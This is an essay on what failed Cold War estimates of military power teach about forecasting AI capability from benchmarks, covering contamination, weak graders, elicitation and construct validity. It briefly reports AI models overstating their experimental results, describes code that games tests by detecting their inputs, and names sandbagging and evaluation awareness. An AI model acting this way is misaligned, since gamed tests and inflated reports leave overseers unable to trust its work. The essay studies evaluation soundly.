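# What failed estimates of military power teach about predicting AI capability from evaluations

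## Estimating armies from counts and AI systems from test scores

Military analysts have to estimate how an army would perform in a war that has not happened yet, and they usually start from counts of soldiers, divisions, tanks and aircraft. A *paper estimate* is a judgement of military power based on such counts, or on a model that uses them. The *field result* is what the army then does in war, and it has often differed greatly from the paper estimate. People who forecast artificial intelligence have a similar problem, but they start from the scores that AI systems get on tests. For them, the field result is what a system achieves in real work.

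*Net assessment* is a kind of military analysis that compares two sides by how they would fare against each other, not only by what each one has. An analyst assessing two tank fleets starts with the totals and tries to work out which fleet would win, where, and under what circumstances.

### Andrew Marshall and the Office of Net Assessment

The practice of net assessment owes most to Andrew Marshall, an American analyst. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) traces his career from graduate study in Chicago to the RAND Corporation, a research institute where he worked from 1949 among the first civilian nuclear strategists, and then to a short spell under Henry Kissinger at the National Security Council. In 1973 the Pentagon created the Office of Net Assessment and made Marshall its director, a post he held until January 2015, when he was 93. According to the Center for a New American Security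 (CNAS, 2025), the office had to give the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including its current state, its trends, each side's advantages, and the problems and opportunities ahead.

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. He moved its civilian staff to other jobs, sent its military officers back to their services and told the department to end its research contracts, but he also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said a rebuilt office would follow the department's strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Historical Office, Office of the Secretary of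 War, 2026), which runs to June 2026, still lists the director's post as disestablished.

Schutte holds that Marshall had formed most of his ideas about net assessment before the office existed. Several appear in a 22-page paper he wrote at RAND for a political science meeting in September 1966.

### What Marshall thought was wrong with counting

Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, took as his typical example the yearbook of the Institute for Strategic Studies, which covered the forces of the Communist and Western alliances. For each country, it listed the population, length of military service, defence budget, and counts of forces, from divisions of each type to bombers, missiles and ships. Marshall thought these yearbooks very useful, but he called tabulating forces "an evasion of the problem of estimating military power" because a table doesn't show what one country's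 forces could do to another's. To predict how a war would go, readers have to add a theory of how battles come out. Most assume, without noticing, that equal forces have equal power. Marshall gave one counterexample, the German victory of 1940 over French and British forces of about the same size and equipment.

A slightly better tool is the *force ratio*, one side's counted or scored strength divided by the other's. Planners in Marshall's day commonly assumed that an attacker needed a local ratio of three to one. The ratio compares the two armies' strength but leaves out nearly everything else about them. Marshall found the standard methods as a group "impressionistic and crude" and reasonably suggested treating counts as inputs to an estimate.

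Adding more factors to the count does not solve the problem. A later commentary in The Diplomat on Marshall's paper describes an analyst who adds training, morale, staff colleges, command systems and doctrine to the usual totals. This gives a more detailed description of one army, but it still leaves out how each side's actions in a war change what the other side can do.

Marshall argued that power exists only in relation to an opponent. He objected to the statement that American forces of 1966 were more powerful than those of 1960, since other countries had been arming too. The same two countries may also fight in very different circumstances, so Marshall wanted estimates for a range of *contingencies*, each specifying where the fighting takes place, how the war began, and what technology each side has by then.

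One exercise he described shows how much a contingency can matter. Analysts drew lines on a map of Asia marking how far out the United States and China could each keep a fixed number of units supplied at a standard level of activity over the existing roads, railways and ports. The line where the two countries were equal lay rather far inland, even in terrain as difficult as India's northern border, although common opinion gave China the advantage on its own continent. The analysts could not have found this by counting Chinese and American divisions, however accurately.

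If power depends on which countries are fighting and where, it may not even be possible to rank countries consistently. Marshall doubted that military power is *transitive*, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. He gave no example, but suppose country A has a navy that can starve the island B into surrender, B has bombers that can wreck C's few industrial cities, and C has a large army on A's land border that could overrun A in a month. Each country would beat one of the others and lose to the other, so any ranking of the three by power would be wrong about at least one war. Marshall also warned against simply adding up the forces of allies, because those forces differ in training and support, and the allied governments may want different things in a crisis.

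Marshall's last objection concerned the better studies, which did calculate how a battle would go. He wrote that such calculations tend to assume "equally adroit handling and use of the forces on both sides". This assumption leaves out differences in *force employment*, which is how an army uses what it has, including doctrine, tactics, concentration and command. From his reading of history, Marshall thought evenly matched handling was neither the most likely case nor the most important one. He wanted a method that allowed for "the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning".

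He acknowledged that he did not have such a method. He thought an adequate estimate needed a description of one's own current and future forces, a description of the opponent's, and a way to calculate who would win in each specified contingency. The last of these was missing in 1966. The paper also gives little evidence. It has one sentence on 1940 and no tally of how often counts had pointed to the wrong winner, so it shows that counts can mislead badly, but not how often they do.

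### How an AI system gets its score

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most common kind is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 54 benchmarking studies of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. About 2% concerned defence.

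SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, shows how a score is produced. It consists of real problems from software projects on GitHub, each with automatic checks that pass only if the fault has been fixed. A tester puts the model inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. The model reads each problem and edits the code, and then the checks run on the result. If the model fixes 400 problems out of 500, it scores 80%.

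The tester chooses how to word the instructions, which tools and how much computing time to give the model, and how many attempts to allow. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through choices like these or through extra training. Two testers can give the same model the same 500 problems and report different scores because one put more effort into elicitation.

Some evaluators prefer to report a *time horizon*. They measure how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at that rate completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A time horizon is easier to picture than a score of 80% on SWE-bench, but it still describes only how the model did on the tasks in the test, under the conditions of that test.

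How far we can generalize from a score in either form depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. SWE-bench plainly measures how well a system fixes faults that somebody has already described and that a machine can check, but a working programmer also has to find out what the customer wanted. CSIS makes the same complaint about older benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense, which consist of fixed questions, while a military staff works with partial information and an enemy trying to mislead it. The complaint is reasonable, but CSIS is proposing its own defence benchmarks and does not report how far performance drops from the test to work in a headquarters.

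AI forecasters have two advantages over readers of a military yearbook. First, a benchmark records something the model did, so it is more like a gunnery trial than a count of the tanks an army owns. Second, testers can repeat a benchmark with one condition changed, as many times as their budget allows, while military analysts cannot rerun the campaigns of 1940.

War always involves an opponent, but much of the work people want from AI does not. A bug in a program, for example, does not change to avoid being found. Marshall's point about relative power therefore applies fully to contested work, such as breaking into computer networks or defending them, and only partly to other work, while his point about contingencies applies to both kinds.

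### Three things a forecaster may want to predict

Forecasts about AI often go wrong because the forecaster uses evidence about one thing to draw a conclusion about another. A forecast might predict the score on a future test, success on a real task, or the effect on an organisation or on the world.

Marshall tried to predict what forces the Soviet Union would have in the future, which is a separate question from how well they would fight. Predicting next year's score for the successor to a model that passes 80% of SWE-bench is a similar problem. Marshall found that knowing an opponent's present forces helps for only a few years, because most of a military budget goes on programmes from earlier years. Beyond four or five years, a forecaster needs to understand how the organisation makes decisions. Analysts tended instead to imagine a single rational planner. In a RAND planning game, players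 who designed forces for the two sides scrapped obsolete weapons much faster than real military bureaucracies do. Future AI scores likewise depend on what a handful of companies decide to train their models for. Those companies can change course faster than a defence ministry can, so present scores are probably useful for a shorter time than Marshall found for present forces.

A software firm thinking of buying the model cares instead about whether it will fix faults in the firm's own code. That code may be older and messier than most code on GitHub and have no automatic checks, and a fix counts only if a colleague accepts it. Evidence that the model can do this comes from trials on real work, and the benchmark score is a reason to run one.

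Governments and the firm's owners want to know about effects, such as whether the firm ships better software or needs fewer programmers. Even a reliable success rate on real tasks isn't enough to answer this, because programmers may spend the time they save writing code on checking it. CSIS recommends *uplift studies*, which compare the same task done with and without AI assistance. These measure the difference the model makes to the people using it, which is closer to what the owners want to know, although one task is still a small part of what a firm does.

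CSIS also gives an example of how easily the three are confused. Its essay links SWE-bench to economic value because each solved problem has a price, which is taken to show how much labour cost a model could replace. Going straight from a test score to a lower wage bill assumes that the firm would accept every fix that passes the checks, and that each accepted fix saves the hours a programmer would have spent. The essay later cites a study in which developers using AI tools took longer over their work. That finding may well not hold for later tools, but it is enough to show that the price of a solved test problem and the saving to an employer are different quantities.

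### Why "the model can do X" is unfinished

Marshall's demand for a stated contingency applies directly to AI. Suppose someone reports that a model can break into company networks. The task is vague, because a network may have five machines or fifty thousand, and "break into" may mean reading one employee's email or taking control of everything. The report also leaves out what tools and budget the model had, whether its user was a novice or a professional who steered it past the hard parts, and whether anybody was defending the network.

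A complete capability claim, with invented figures, might read: "Given a command line, ordinary scanning software and $200 of computing per attempt, the model takes control of a practice network of 20 machines in half of its attempts, with no human help and nobody watching for intruders." Readers can use these details to judge how the result might change under other conditions. The success rate may fall to almost nothing if an alert security team defends the network, and it may rise if the budget increases to $20,000 or an expert works with the model. A claim that left out the conditions would sound equally true in all of these cases.

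### Errors in both directions

A forecast is an *overestimate* if it is above the field result and an *underestimate* if it is below it. In war, overrating one army means underrating its opponent. Analysts who expected a stalemate in 1940 because the two sides had equal numbers overrated the Allies and underrated the Germans.

AI forecasts miss on both sides too, for reasons that are easy to see in advance. Test tasks are usually cleaner than real ones, which pushes forecasts too high. Testers often give a model less time, money and ingenuity than a determined user would, which pushes forecasts too low. The same score can even produce both errors at once. A model that passes 60% of a test with a basic scaffold may disappoint an office that hands it a disorderly archive, and surprise a team of engineers who spend a month building tools for it. Caution is therefore no reason to shade every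 score downwards, or upwards. The direction of the correction depends on which conditions differ between the test and the use, and a forecaster has to go through them one at a time:

1. Establish what the count contains. Soviet divisions were not all alike, and neither are passed test items.
2. Decide whether to combine several counts into one score, as analysts did for the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact and as the makers of AI indices do now.
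3. Ask how the owner will use the thing. For France in 1940 this was a matter of force employment; for a model it is largely elicitation.
4. Put in the opponent, and the gap in skill between the two sides. Iraq in 1991 is the military case, and tests of AI in cyberattack are the nearest equivalent.
5. Check supply and support, which the Russian columns advancing on Kyiv in 2022 needed and which a model needs in an office.
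6. Allow for adaptation after the date of the estimate, as both armies in Ukraine have adapted and as the developers and users of AI do.
7. Find out whether behaviour under inspection matches behaviour at other times. Armies have had poor morale and false readiness reports. AI models may show *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that they are probably being tested, or *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test.
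8. Score earlier estimates against what happened, and state the new forecast precisely enough that events could prove it wrong.

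## What a count contains, from Soviet divisions to passed test items

A division is a large army unit with its own infantry, tanks and artillery. For much of the Cold War, Western governments judged the Soviet army mainly by how many divisions it had. In 1963, American analysts checked the total division by division and found that it included both units that were ready to fight and units with hardly any soldiers, and that no evidence supported a large part of it.

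### McNamara's question

American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s credited the Soviet Union with 175 active divisions and another 125 within 30 days of mobilisation. *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, a 2012 CIA publication by former agency analysts Joan Bird and John Bird, traces these numbers to captured Soviet papers, defectors' accounts and scattered other reports. The estimators included many units known from Stalin's time and had few ways to check that those units still existed.

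The 1962 estimate was lower. It counted about 80 combat-ready divisions and 65 that needed substantial reinforcement before fighting. It projected that after 30 days of mobilisation the Soviets would have about 100 ready divisions and 125 less prepared ones, a total of 225, down from 300.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, did not believe the estimates. Early in 1963 he wrote to John McCone, the director of central intelligence, that he could not understand how the Soviets could have so many well-trained and well-equipped divisions when the United States could not afford half that number. The American economy was then probably three times the size of the Soviet one, according to John Bird in the Wilson Center's panel transcript *Assessing Warsaw Pact Military Forces* (2014). McNamara also worried that the estimates were leading NATO allies to despair of ever having adequate forces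 without nuclear weapons.

Alain Enthoven, an economist who ran McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, compared the two armies in an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH. The Soviet army had about 2 million soldiers and supposedly 175 divisions, while the American army had about 1 million soldiers and 16 divisions. That is roughly 11,400 soldiers per Soviet division and 62,500 per American division. The US Army held that each division in Europe, with its supporting artillery, engineers and other units, needed 30,000 men in peacetime and 45,000 in war. At 30,000 men each, 175 Soviet divisions would have needed 5.25 million soldiers. Even at half that size, they would have needed 2.6 million, more than the whole Soviet army. Either Soviet divisions were very small or there were fewer than 175 of them, and both turned out to be true.

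### The recount of 1963

In the spring of 1963, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) formed a joint team to recount the Soviet divisions, with instructions to discard all past positions.

No single source could settle the question. Military attachés could look at a barracks from outside, but reservists in training or a second unit on the same site made it hard to judge how many soldiers belonged there. In East Germany, observers could roughly count the soldiers in small units on the move. A defector could usually describe little beyond the small unit he had served in.

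Two newer sources helped. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who worked for Western intelligence in 1961 and 1962, had photographed secret military documents on Soviet mobilisation plans. These described three classes of division, from full strength down to *cadre* divisions, which were skeleton units that would take in reservists before they fought. The documents did not give the number of divisions in each class. The other source, the Corona satellite programme, had begun photographing Soviet military installations in 1960. Its pictures were blurry but covered the whole country. According to Bird, analysts could tell whether a site had a tank training range beside it or was just a factory unconnected to the army.

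The team examined the divisions one at a time. The analysts could confirm from a photograph that a unit of about the right size existed at a known place, and Penkovsky's documents helped them judge what kind of unit it probably was.

Analysts concluded with high confidence that between 115 and 135 Soviet divisions had existed in the first half of 1963, including 22 to 45 cadre divisions. The total could have been as low as 100 or as high as 150. They found no basis for the 125 additional divisions that earlier estimates had projected within 30 days.

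The old figure of 175 active divisions was 30% to 52% higher than the new range. Part of the gap arose because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had cut the army in the meantime. The 1962 estimate of 145 divisions fell within the outer limits of the new one. The biggest mistake concerned the reserves, and it came from counting unseen divisions the same way as observed ones. The older estimates had expected a mobilised army of 300 divisions, more than twice what the team could find.

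The recount was still an estimate. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never fought, so neither number can be checked against the results of a war.

It also left open how good the divisions were. A second joint team studied this through 1967 and 1968, using much sharper pictures from a newer satellite, the KH-7, to count the tanks, trucks and guns at a base. Photographs of the Soviet force sent to Cuba in 1962 had already shown analysts what a full regiment looked like in the field. The team found a gap between what Soviet military journals described and the condition of typical units.

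In 1969, the CIA still listed major uncertainties, the most serious being the organisation and capability of support services above division level, which would have had to bring fuel, ammunition and spare parts forward. It also did not know the peacetime manpower of many combat support units inside the Soviet Union. The CIA thought that studying supply needed different methods and depended more on sources other than photographs, so more photographs would not have solved the problem. After six years of good work, American analysts who could count a division's tanks still did not know how long it could keep fighting.

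### Counting divisions, soldiers or tanks

Enthoven advised counting men, guns and tanks instead of divisions. When his analysts did so, they found that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe. In *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, his interviewer described the result as approximate parity in men, tanks and guns.

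Other counts were less reassuring. Major General Paul Gorman, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1979), reproduced a comparison by John Collins, a defence analyst at the Library of Congress. For 1970, it gave these totals for the forces that mattered most in central Europe:

| What Collins counted | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions, including first-line reserves | 55 | 88 |
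| Soldiers | 1,524,300 | 1,190,000 |
| Medium tanks | 6,535 | 14,500 |

NATO had 28% more soldiers than the Warsaw Pact, but 38% fewer divisions and less than half as many tanks. A reader could call either side stronger depending on which figure they chose. Enthoven was right that a Soviet division was not equal to an American one, but counting soldiers and tanks instead of divisions did not entirely eliminate the Warsaw Pact's advantage.

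Collins's notes also show that an army's division count and its strength can change independently. Between 1970 and 1977, the British Army gained a division on paper by adding a division headquarters but no brigades, the smaller units that make up a division. In the same years, three West German divisions each grew from two brigades to three, which made them much stronger without changing the count.

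Even an army's count of its own equipment can be wrong. When the United States prepared its figures for a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, it found 860 more American tanks there than it had thought. Bird told the Wilson Center panel that newer models had replaced these tanks, which then stayed in a depot, listed in another organisation's records.

Errors about the Soviet army mostly made it look larger, and some critics thought this was not accidental. Gorman quotes Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon official, who charged that the DIA tended to credit the Soviets with a capability when it did not know whether they had it. Cordesman also charged that military and civilian bureaucracies needed high estimates to justify forces and weapons. He was arguing a case, and Gorman reports the charge without testing it, but the 125 missing divisions are consistent with it.

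Many officials also believed that overestimating an enemy was safer than underestimating it. Enthoven disagreed. He thought NATO governments had neglected their conventional forces because they believed the situation was hopeless, and that Khrushchev had been bolder in 1961 because he saw that the Americans felt weak.

### The German undercount of 1941

German intelligence had misjudged the same army in the opposite direction. On 11 August 1941, seven weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the chief of the German General Staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. He added that many of the new divisions were poorly armed and poorly led, but that whenever the Germans smashed a dozen, the Soviets put up another dozen. The historian Geoffrey Megargee, who quotes the entry in *Rejecting Catastrophe* (2019),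 warns that Halder edited his diary heavily after the war, but other figures support the entry. The Germans believed the Red Army had 2 million men, and by the day of the invasion it had over 5 million.

Megargee's numbers let us divide the error into two parts. On 1 August the Soviets had 401 divisions, after forming 144 new ones and losing 46 since the invasion began, so they must have started with about 303. The Germans had missed roughly 100 divisions that already existed, and had not foreseen that the Soviets could raise 144 more in about 40 days. German intelligence had estimated that the Soviets lacked the reserves to replace the armies near the frontier.

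The Germans overestimated the number of units in those frontier districts by 30% to 50%, but underestimated the Red Army as a whole. Both errors made their plan look better than it was, because they intended to destroy most of the Red Army close to the border, and less of it was there than they thought.

Megargee blames racist contempt for the enemy, overconfidence after the victory over France, faults in the German staff system and the difficulty of gathering intelligence in the Soviet Union. The American estimators of the 1950s were instead inclined to overestimate the enemy. Their figure of 125 divisions in 30 days looks less odd next to the Soviet Union's 144 in 1941, but in 1963 nobody had evidence that it could do something similar again.

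### What a passed test item contains

An AI model's score is also a total of unlike units. In the earlier example, a model passed 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench. Some of those passes will be sound repairs, but others may be repairs memorized from training or poor repairs that a loose test accepted. Some of the 100 failures may be correct repairs that a faulty test rejected.

It is hard to know how much capability a passed test item indicates. A benchmark has no real counterpart to the phantom divisions, since it counts only what the model did.

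*Contamination* means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its problems come from public projects, which also show the original programmer's repair. A model trained on those pages may reproduce the repair from memory. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 problems and can solve 60% of the other 400 unaided. It passes 340 problems and scores 68%, but a firm should expect it to solve only 60% of equally difficult problems in private code. Contamination therefore makes forecasts of real work too high, by an amount that depends on the share of memorised items. Outsiders can rarely establish that share because developers seldom publish their training data.

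Knowing about a method can affect a model's score even when the model has never seen the test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but they did not fully solve the task either.

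Prior knowledge may not explain the whole improvement, because the newer models may also have been more capable. Epoch AI's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. It does show that the later results are poor evidence of inventiveness, because the models already knew about what they were supposed to invent.

Whether prior knowledge spoils a test depends on what the forecaster wants to claim. The test cannot show that AI can discover new methods if the model has already read about the method. It is still a fair test of whether AI can apply published methods, because reading about them is part of that job, as it is for human engineers. Similarly, the cadre divisions were of little use for an attack on the first day of a war, but a planner thinking about the third month had good reason to count them.

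*Faulty items* usually make a model look worse than it is. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have two reasonable readings, or an automatic check may require something the instructions never mentioned. A few faulty items hardly matter when scores are around 50%, but they matter a great deal near the top. If 20 of 500 items have wrong keys, a perfect model would score 96%. A model that scores 94% would have 30 failures, and a forecaster who treated them all as things the model cannot do might be wrong about 20 of them. A score of 99% on the same test would be suspicious, because a model can match a wrong key only by luck or by having seen it.

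### Code that passes and code that people accept

A *weak grader* accepts work that a competent person would send back. Automatic checks run a program on certain inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A repair can pass these checks even if it is unreadable, duplicates code from elsewhere in the project, or breaks something they don't cover. In the worst case, a model writes code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without repairing anything.

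In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared automatic checks with the judgement of people who know the code. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff reviewed it and found none that a project could have merged as it stood. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. Much of the code worked as intended, so it could still have saved a programmer some time.

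METR ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench itself for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic checks. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, only about 200 of the 400 passes in our example would be acceptable repairs, and the score would fall from 80% to 40%.

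That correction is as large as the one McNamara's team made, but a forecaster shouldn't apply it mechanically to current models, because the repairs came from models of 2024 and 2025. Those models also didn't get the chance a human contributor normally has to respond to a reviewer's comments, and one round of revision might have made many of the rejected repairs acceptable.

In research, the gap between doing the work and producing an acceptable result can be even wider. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished studies, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who ran the original studies judged the results and rejected both. A grader that only checked whether the experiments ran would have passed both. Two questions are far too few to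 estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their own question.

### Passing once and passing every time

A pass usually means the model got an item right on one try. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may fail the item on the next try. It may also fail when a tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter.

Google researchers measured the difference between answering correctly once and doing so consistently, using 544 questions that are easy for people (Kelly and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, so their failure rate rose from about 3% to 14%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped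 much less with perception than with text.

A small error rate can grow like this over repeated tries. If a model has a 97% chance of getting any question right, and each try is independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads a diagram once will probably misread it again, so the calculation is only a rough guide to how much requiring consistent answers lowers a score.

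Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks show how hard a problem a model can solve but hide its failures on easy ones. Their own figures probably exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because they built the exam from easy questions that some model had already got wrong rather than from a random sample.

The figure a forecaster should use depends on the consequences of an error. A system that pays invoices without supervision has to be right every time, so the consistent score is closer to the truth and the single-try score is too high. By contrast, a team looking for a flaw in a program can run a model ten times and throw away the nine useless answers, as long as it can recognise the good one. If the model succeeds on 30% of independent tries, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the single-try score would be a serious underestimate.

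### From items to an ability

Even if every item is sound, new to the model and strictly graded, most people who quote the score want to know about something broader than those items, such as "programming" or "mathematical reasoning". Social scientists call such a quantity a *construct*, because nobody can measure it directly the way they can measure height. Construct validity is how well results on the items support conclusions about the construct.

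*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, describes several ways to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, most of them taken from psychological testing. *Face validity* is whether the test looks reasonable at first sight. *Content validity* is whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being tested. SWE-bench does well on face validity but less well on content validity, because its tasks describe the bugs to be fixed and so don't test whether a model can discover them.

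Two more kinds of validity depend on comparing tests. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less with tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the many mathematics benchmarks as its example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

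The simplest mathematical form of this idea is the *latent factor model*, which treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a private part. For a model's score *x* on test *i*, it can be written as

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

where *f* is the model's hidden ability, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly test *i* depends on that ability, and *e*ᵢ is everything peculiar to the test, including measurement error. If the *e* terms are large, a high score on one test says little about the next one. If every test in existence depends on the same *f*, on the other hand, the tests may agree with one another without measuring mathematics in particular.

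With AI models, agreement between tests is the easier condition to meet, because newer and larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Scores on a mathematics test and a history test may well rise together from one year to the next. A forecaster learns more from cases where scores diverge. If a model does very well on an old, public mathematics test and poorly on a new one of similar difficulty, contamination is an obvious possible explanation.

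In these terms, McNamara had noticed a failure of convergent validity. The number of divisions, the number of soldiers and the size of the economy should all have indicated the strength of the Soviet army, but only the number of divisions suggested an overwhelming force.

### Checks a forecaster can run

The joint team of 1963 got its result by examining individual divisions, and the easiest way to check a benchmark is to examine individual items. A forecaster who reads 30 randomly chosen passes and 30 randomly chosen failures with someone who knows the work will soon find out whether the passes are usable and whether the model, rather than the test, caused the failures. If 10 of the 30 passes are unusable, the true share of unusable passes is uncertain but very unlikely to be near zero.

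The forecaster should then break up the score, as the team separated cadre divisions from the rest. For a programming test, the forecaster might report the share of items passed, the share passed on all five of five tries, and the share a maintainer would accept. These can easily be 80%, 65% and 40% for the same model. The forecaster can then choose the figure that fits the use instead of arguing about which is the model's real score.

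Testers can roughly check for contamination by comparing a model's results on items published before its training ended with its results on items published afterward. If the newer items are equally hard and the model does much worse on them, some of its success on the older items probably came from memory. Private test items are better, as long as they stay private, and rewording public items is an easier but less effective alternative.

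An unknown should stay unknown in the final estimate. The 1969 report did this well by naming supply as a gap instead of guessing. The older estimates had filled a gap with 125 divisions. An AI forecaster makes the same mistake by assuming that a model which passes every coding test can also maintain a large system for a year, when nobody has tested that. Assuming that it can't would be equally unfounded.

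McNamara checked the count of 175 Soviet divisions by asking what else would have to be true. If the divisions were like American ones, the Soviets needed several million more soldiers and a much larger economy. The same reasoning works for AI. A developer might report that a model completes 80% of half-day programming tasks for a few dollars each. At a firm where such tasks take up half of all programming hours, the model could in principle take over about 40% of the total. If the firm has used the model for six months and its programmers still spend as long on these tasks as before, that doesn't fit with the reported result. The test items may be easier than the firm's tasks, checking the model's work may take up the time saved, or the firm may have been slow to change how it works. The check doesn't show which explanation is right, just as it didn't show McNamara how many divisions there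 were, but it does show that the discrepancy should be investigated.

An estimate has to be checked against independent evidence. In 1941 the Germans believed the Soviets had 200 divisions and 2 million soldiers, or 10,000 soldiers per division. The two figures were consistent with each other, but both were far too low. A comparison with the Soviet population, which was about twice Germany's, might have led the Germans to doubt that the Soviets had fewer men in uniform than the 3 million Germans who were about to invade. Two AI benchmarks that draw on the same public code and use the same kind of automatic check can also agree with each other and both be misleading. A maintainer's decision to accept or reject the work is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the check that produced the score.

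## Combining counts into one score, from the NATO balance to AI indices

Even when analysts have counted an army's weapons correctly, they have to decide how to combine the counts into one score. A tank and a howitzer do different jobs, so adding them together requires deciding how many howitzers a tank is worth.

Suppose army A has 100 tanks and 300 guns, and army B has 200 tanks and 150 guns. A leads by 400 to 350 if a tank counts the same as a gun, but B leads by 750 to 600 if a tank counts as three guns. They are equal when a tank counts as one and a half guns. An analyst who values a tank at somewhere between one and two guns therefore can't tell which army is stronger, even with perfect counts.

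### Scoring a division

Early scoring methods, called firepower scores, rated each weapon by the damage its ammunition would probably do in a day of fighting. The scores left out the weapon's ability to move and to survive enemy fire. In the 1970s the US Army developed a fuller method called WEI/WUV, short for weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values. The Congressional Budget Office used it in a June 1988 study of the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

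The method has two steps. First, the Army compared each weapon with a standard weapon of the same type, judging its firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The standard tank was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00, and the newer M1A1 scored 1.34. Second, the Army pooled the opinions of military experts to give each type of weapon a weight. For defensive operations in Europe, a standard tank was worth 94 points and a rifle about 4. A unit's score is the sum, over all its weapons, of

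number of weapons × effectiveness index × category weight

An analyst then divides the total by the score of an American armoured division, 130,458 points. The result is the unit's strength in *armoured division equivalents*, or ADEs. The Congressional Budget Office worked through an illustrative division:

| Type of weapon | Number | Number × index | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
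| Antitank weapons | 690 | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Rifles and machine guns | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 95 | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defence guns | 24 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Total | | | | 122,305 |

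Dividing 122,305 by 130,458 gives 0.94 ADEs.

The division's rifles and machine guns contribute more points than all its howitzers and rocket launchers. Because the method is linear, the thousandth rifle adds as much as the first. Another 2,400 rifles would raise the score about as much as doubling the artillery, even if the division had no one to carry them. The Congressional Budget Office warned that anyone who designed a division to maximise its score for the money would fill it with whichever weapon gave the most points per dollar.

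Soviet officers solved the same problem in much the same way. An article in the Soviet journal *Military Thought*, which the CIA circulated as *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units* (1976), argued that comparing two forces required "coefficients of commensurability" to allow for differences in the quality of equipment. The CIA (1977) then compared a Soviet list of ratings with the American ADEs and found that they gave nearly identical ratios of Pact to NATO strength in central Europe.

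It is somewhat reassuring that two hostile general staffs agreed. But the CIA also concluded that they had used broadly similar methods, so both sets of ratings would omit anything those methods left out.

### One balance, several ratios

The Congressional Budget Office's figures let a reader make the Warsaw Pact more than twice as strong as NATO or slightly weaker:

| What is compared | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
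|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers, all Europe | 42,000 | 18,350 | 2.3 |
| Tanks, all Europe | 52,000 | 24,250 | 2.1 |
| Divisions, all Europe | 230 | 121 | 1.9 |
| Divisions available for the central region | 121 | 72 | 1.7 |
| The same divisions in ADEs | 75 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Active ground troops, with France and Spain | 2,292,000 | 2,385,000 | 0.96 |
| Divisions already in or near the two Germanies and Czechoslovakia | 40 | 42 | 0.95 |

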